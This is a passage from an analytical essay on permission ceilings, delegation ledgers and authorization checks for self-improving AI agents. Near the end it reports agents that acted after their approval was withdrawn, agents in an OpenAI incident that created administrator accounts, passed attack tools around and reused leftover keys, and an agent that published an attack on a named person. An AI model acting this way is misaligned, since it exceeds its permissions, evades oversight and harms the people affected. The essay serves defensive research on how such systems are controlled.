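Zhang and Zhang turn this into a general method for finding how far an agent could raise its own authority. The method starts with the authority the agent has, adds any authority below the ceiling that the agent could justify with evidence it can already produce, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the agent can produce all the evidence that the grant accepts, the result is the whole of $B$. If pushing instead requires a colleague's signature, which the agent can't forge, the result stays at $\{e, r\}$ until the colleague signs.

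Suppose there is no fixed ceiling, and an agent earns each new power by its conduct. On its first day it can only edit and test. Fifty successful pushes let it release software to customers, and fifty releases let it manage the company's servers. If the agent can produce every record the scheme requires, the only security guarantee is the one that applies at the highest level of permission, because only its own conduct keeps it from reaching that level. This is the reason not to let the record raise $B$. The result is proved, but whether its condition holds is an empirical question, so anyone applying it to a real scheme has to establish which records the agent can produce.

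Below the ceiling, an unreliable record can still be useful. Even if the agent falsifies it completely, the worst result is that all of $B$ becomes active, which the user accepted as a possibility when issuing the grant. The user may also consult the record when deciding whether to issue a wider grant, since that decision is made by a person and not by a rule that the agent can satisfy by itself.

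The user's approvals can also be misleading evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. This is a reason for caution about features like the one in Hermes Agent that proposes permanent approval for commands the user has allowed at least twice.

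### Blocked learning and tired users

A low ceiling makes some learning useless. The agent in the example can store its upload skill but can't use it, even if a shared record of test results would help the whole team. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same drawback in sandboxes, which are safe but need configuring for each new capability. If the ceiling is too high, the theorem guarantees little, and if $B$ contains every possible effect, it guarantees nothing. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing $B$.

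Asking the user more often doesn't solve this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who almost always clicks "yes" may easily miss a harmful one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

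Better questions can reduce the number of prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers the user several boundaries instead of a choice between "allow once" and "always allow". When an agent tries to search for a price list, the user can allow searches in one folder. Later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of the whole home directory triggers a new one. The user can also set absolute prohibitions, which resemble a fixed ceiling because no later approval overrides them.

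On 984 test sequences, ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond what the user had allowed. On records of 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls, or 95.5%. In a study with 16 people, 15 preferred it to the usual prompts. This is good evidence that narrow permissions can be enforced without constantly interrupting the user. But ConLeash checks tool calls rather than changes in the agent, so it wouldn't detect that a different model was using an old permission.

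Suspending a grant could also be less disruptive if the system cancelled only the permissions that a change had affected. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when the user's instructions change. The system records which permissions depend on which parts of an instruction. When the user revises one part, it withdraws the affected permissions, keeps the rest and works out the minimum it has to request. It improved both safety and task success with three models on two tasks. Extending the method to an agent's own learning would be harder, because a revised instruction is visible to the system, whereas a new memory may affect many later decisions in ways that nobody has recorded.

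### The privilege ratchet

In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) emphasize the permissions an agent starts with. They argue that agents which build up tools and skills seldom lose any. If the first version has unrestricted access to files or the network, its successors inherit that access and find new uses for it. They call this the *privilege ratchet* and write that the greatest risk in a line of agents is "effectively fixed at initialization and can only increase thereafter".

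Taken literally, the two halves of that sentence conflict, since a fixed maximum can't increase. Presumably the idea is that generous starting permissions set a minimum level of risk, which later learning adds to. This is an argument rather than a theorem or a measurement. Lin and colleagues tested attacks on Hermes and report that all 40 malicious payloads persisted through its learning process, but that is evidence about harmful content, not permissions. Agents can also lose skills and access. Hermes archives unused skills, and an owner can withdraw access from any agent whose permissions the operating system enforces.

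Zhang and Zhang describe a milder ratchet in their own model. Evidence accumulates during a session and nothing forces the agent to give authority back, so $P_t$ tends to rise to $B$ and stay there. They recommend removing permissions that the agent hasn't used for a while. This limits the damage from accidents, but an attacker could earn the permissions back the same way.

The two arguments are compatible. A fixed ceiling stops the set of permitted effects from growing, but an agent that learns more can do more harm with the same set. If the programmer had carelessly allowed pushes to every branch, the agent might not have known at first how to publish a release. Acquiring that skill later would raise the risk without changing $B$. The ratchet argument is therefore a good reason to set the ceiling low at the start, when the agent can do little with excess permissions and the user is unlikely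 to notice them.

Chen and colleagues, whose rule that usefulness doesn't authorise wider reuse appeared in the first section, apply a similar principle earlier, when the agent decides what to keep. They distinguish permission to store something from *activation authority*, which is permission to let it influence a later decision. The agent could be allowed to store the upload skill without being allowed to use it. This rule and the ceiling catch different mistakes. A check on activation might have stopped the shop agent from applying its advice about the Cancel button to an order that had already shipped, while a ceiling that included refunds would have allowed the refund. But a useful skill that passes the activation check can still request a forbidden effect, which the ceiling would block. Chen and colleagues base their principle on their survey and don't claim to have proved it. They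 also warn that passing a check shows only that an update complies with the rules somebody thought to include.

### When one agent becomes two

The theorem treats authority as a set of effects, without counting how many agents are using it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows why the count matters for systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keep several descendants of one agent. Suppose an agent may spend 100 units of money and produces two successors. Each makes harmless changes and inherits the same spending permission. Together they can spend 200 units without either exceeding its own limit.

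Zhu and Wang solve this with a shared ledger that divides authority instead of copying it. If an agent has already spent $s$ from a budget of $b$, its successors' budgets $b_i$ must satisfy:

$$\sum_i b_i \le b - s$$

An agent that has spent 30 of its 100 units can leave 70 to one successor or 35 to each of two. The ledger retires the old agent in the same step that activates its successors, so the old agent and its successors never hold the authority at the same time. If somebody restores an earlier version, the ledger treats it as a new agent and doesn't refund what the original spent. If the user revokes the original grant, every descendant that depends on it loses its authority, including any that were offline.

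They prove these properties under assumptions much like those of Zhang and Zhang. They also built a prototype, which made the expected decision in all 32 test cases. In one further test, they used the Darwin Gödel Machine's editing tool to apply a change they had written themselves, and the prototype correctly transferred authority to the changed agent. They didn't run the machine's evolutionary search. The tests therefore show that software can carry out the rules, but not how well the rules would work against many agents looking for ways around them.

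### The assumptions in real systems

The systems in the reported incidents didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, so the incidents don't contradict it. They do show how hard those assumptions are to satisfy.

The strongest evidence concerns whether an agent's actions stay within what the user approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws, all since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the user's approval didn't cover what the product then did. Cursor, for example, could show a command while hiding some of its arguments. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a relevant change. In OpenClaw, for example, a user's approval of a script still applied after somebody had rewritten it. These cases show that such failures happen in popular products, but not how often.

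Santos-Grueiro also tested what agents do when permission changes during a task. The prompt told them to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. In 36 runs per model, the system withdrew the approval or changed one of its conditions partway through. When the agents got no notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of the tasks without authority and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With a notice, the figures fell to one and zero. Disobedience alone does not explain the high figures, because the agents could not detect some of the unannounced changes, so the software has to check permission itself.

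His system, CommitGate, makes that check at the moment an action takes effect. In a set of coding tasks, a publishing service without the check accepted all 12 changes that three leading models submitted after losing approval. With the check, the service accepted none, and in 11 of 12 cases the agents published to a separate test area where they still had permission. A proof checker has verified the underlying theorems, but the theorems too assume that every protected effect passes through the check.

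Complete mediation failed in the OpenAI incident, where agents exchanged messages and attack tools through a store meant for installing software. Delegation was not contained either, since a different model later regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. No agent had formally delegated anything, so a rule about what parent agents may pass to subagents wouldn't have applied. Even ordinary delegation may be unreliable, since earlier studies argued that restrictions can lose force as agents restate a task. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents, was designed to test whether this happens to the user's limits when one agent hands work to another.

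The assumption of monitor integrity is doubtful wherever an agent can access its own controls. OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts, and the documented rules of Hermes let its agent edit the file containing its approval settings. A monitor would come closer to meeting the assumption if it ran under a separate account and the agent could not access its settings.

MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh did not require such a failure, because the agent was allowed to publish. Narrower permissions might have required approval for posts about named people, but the monitor would then have had to judge what each post was about, which is much harder than checking a branch name.
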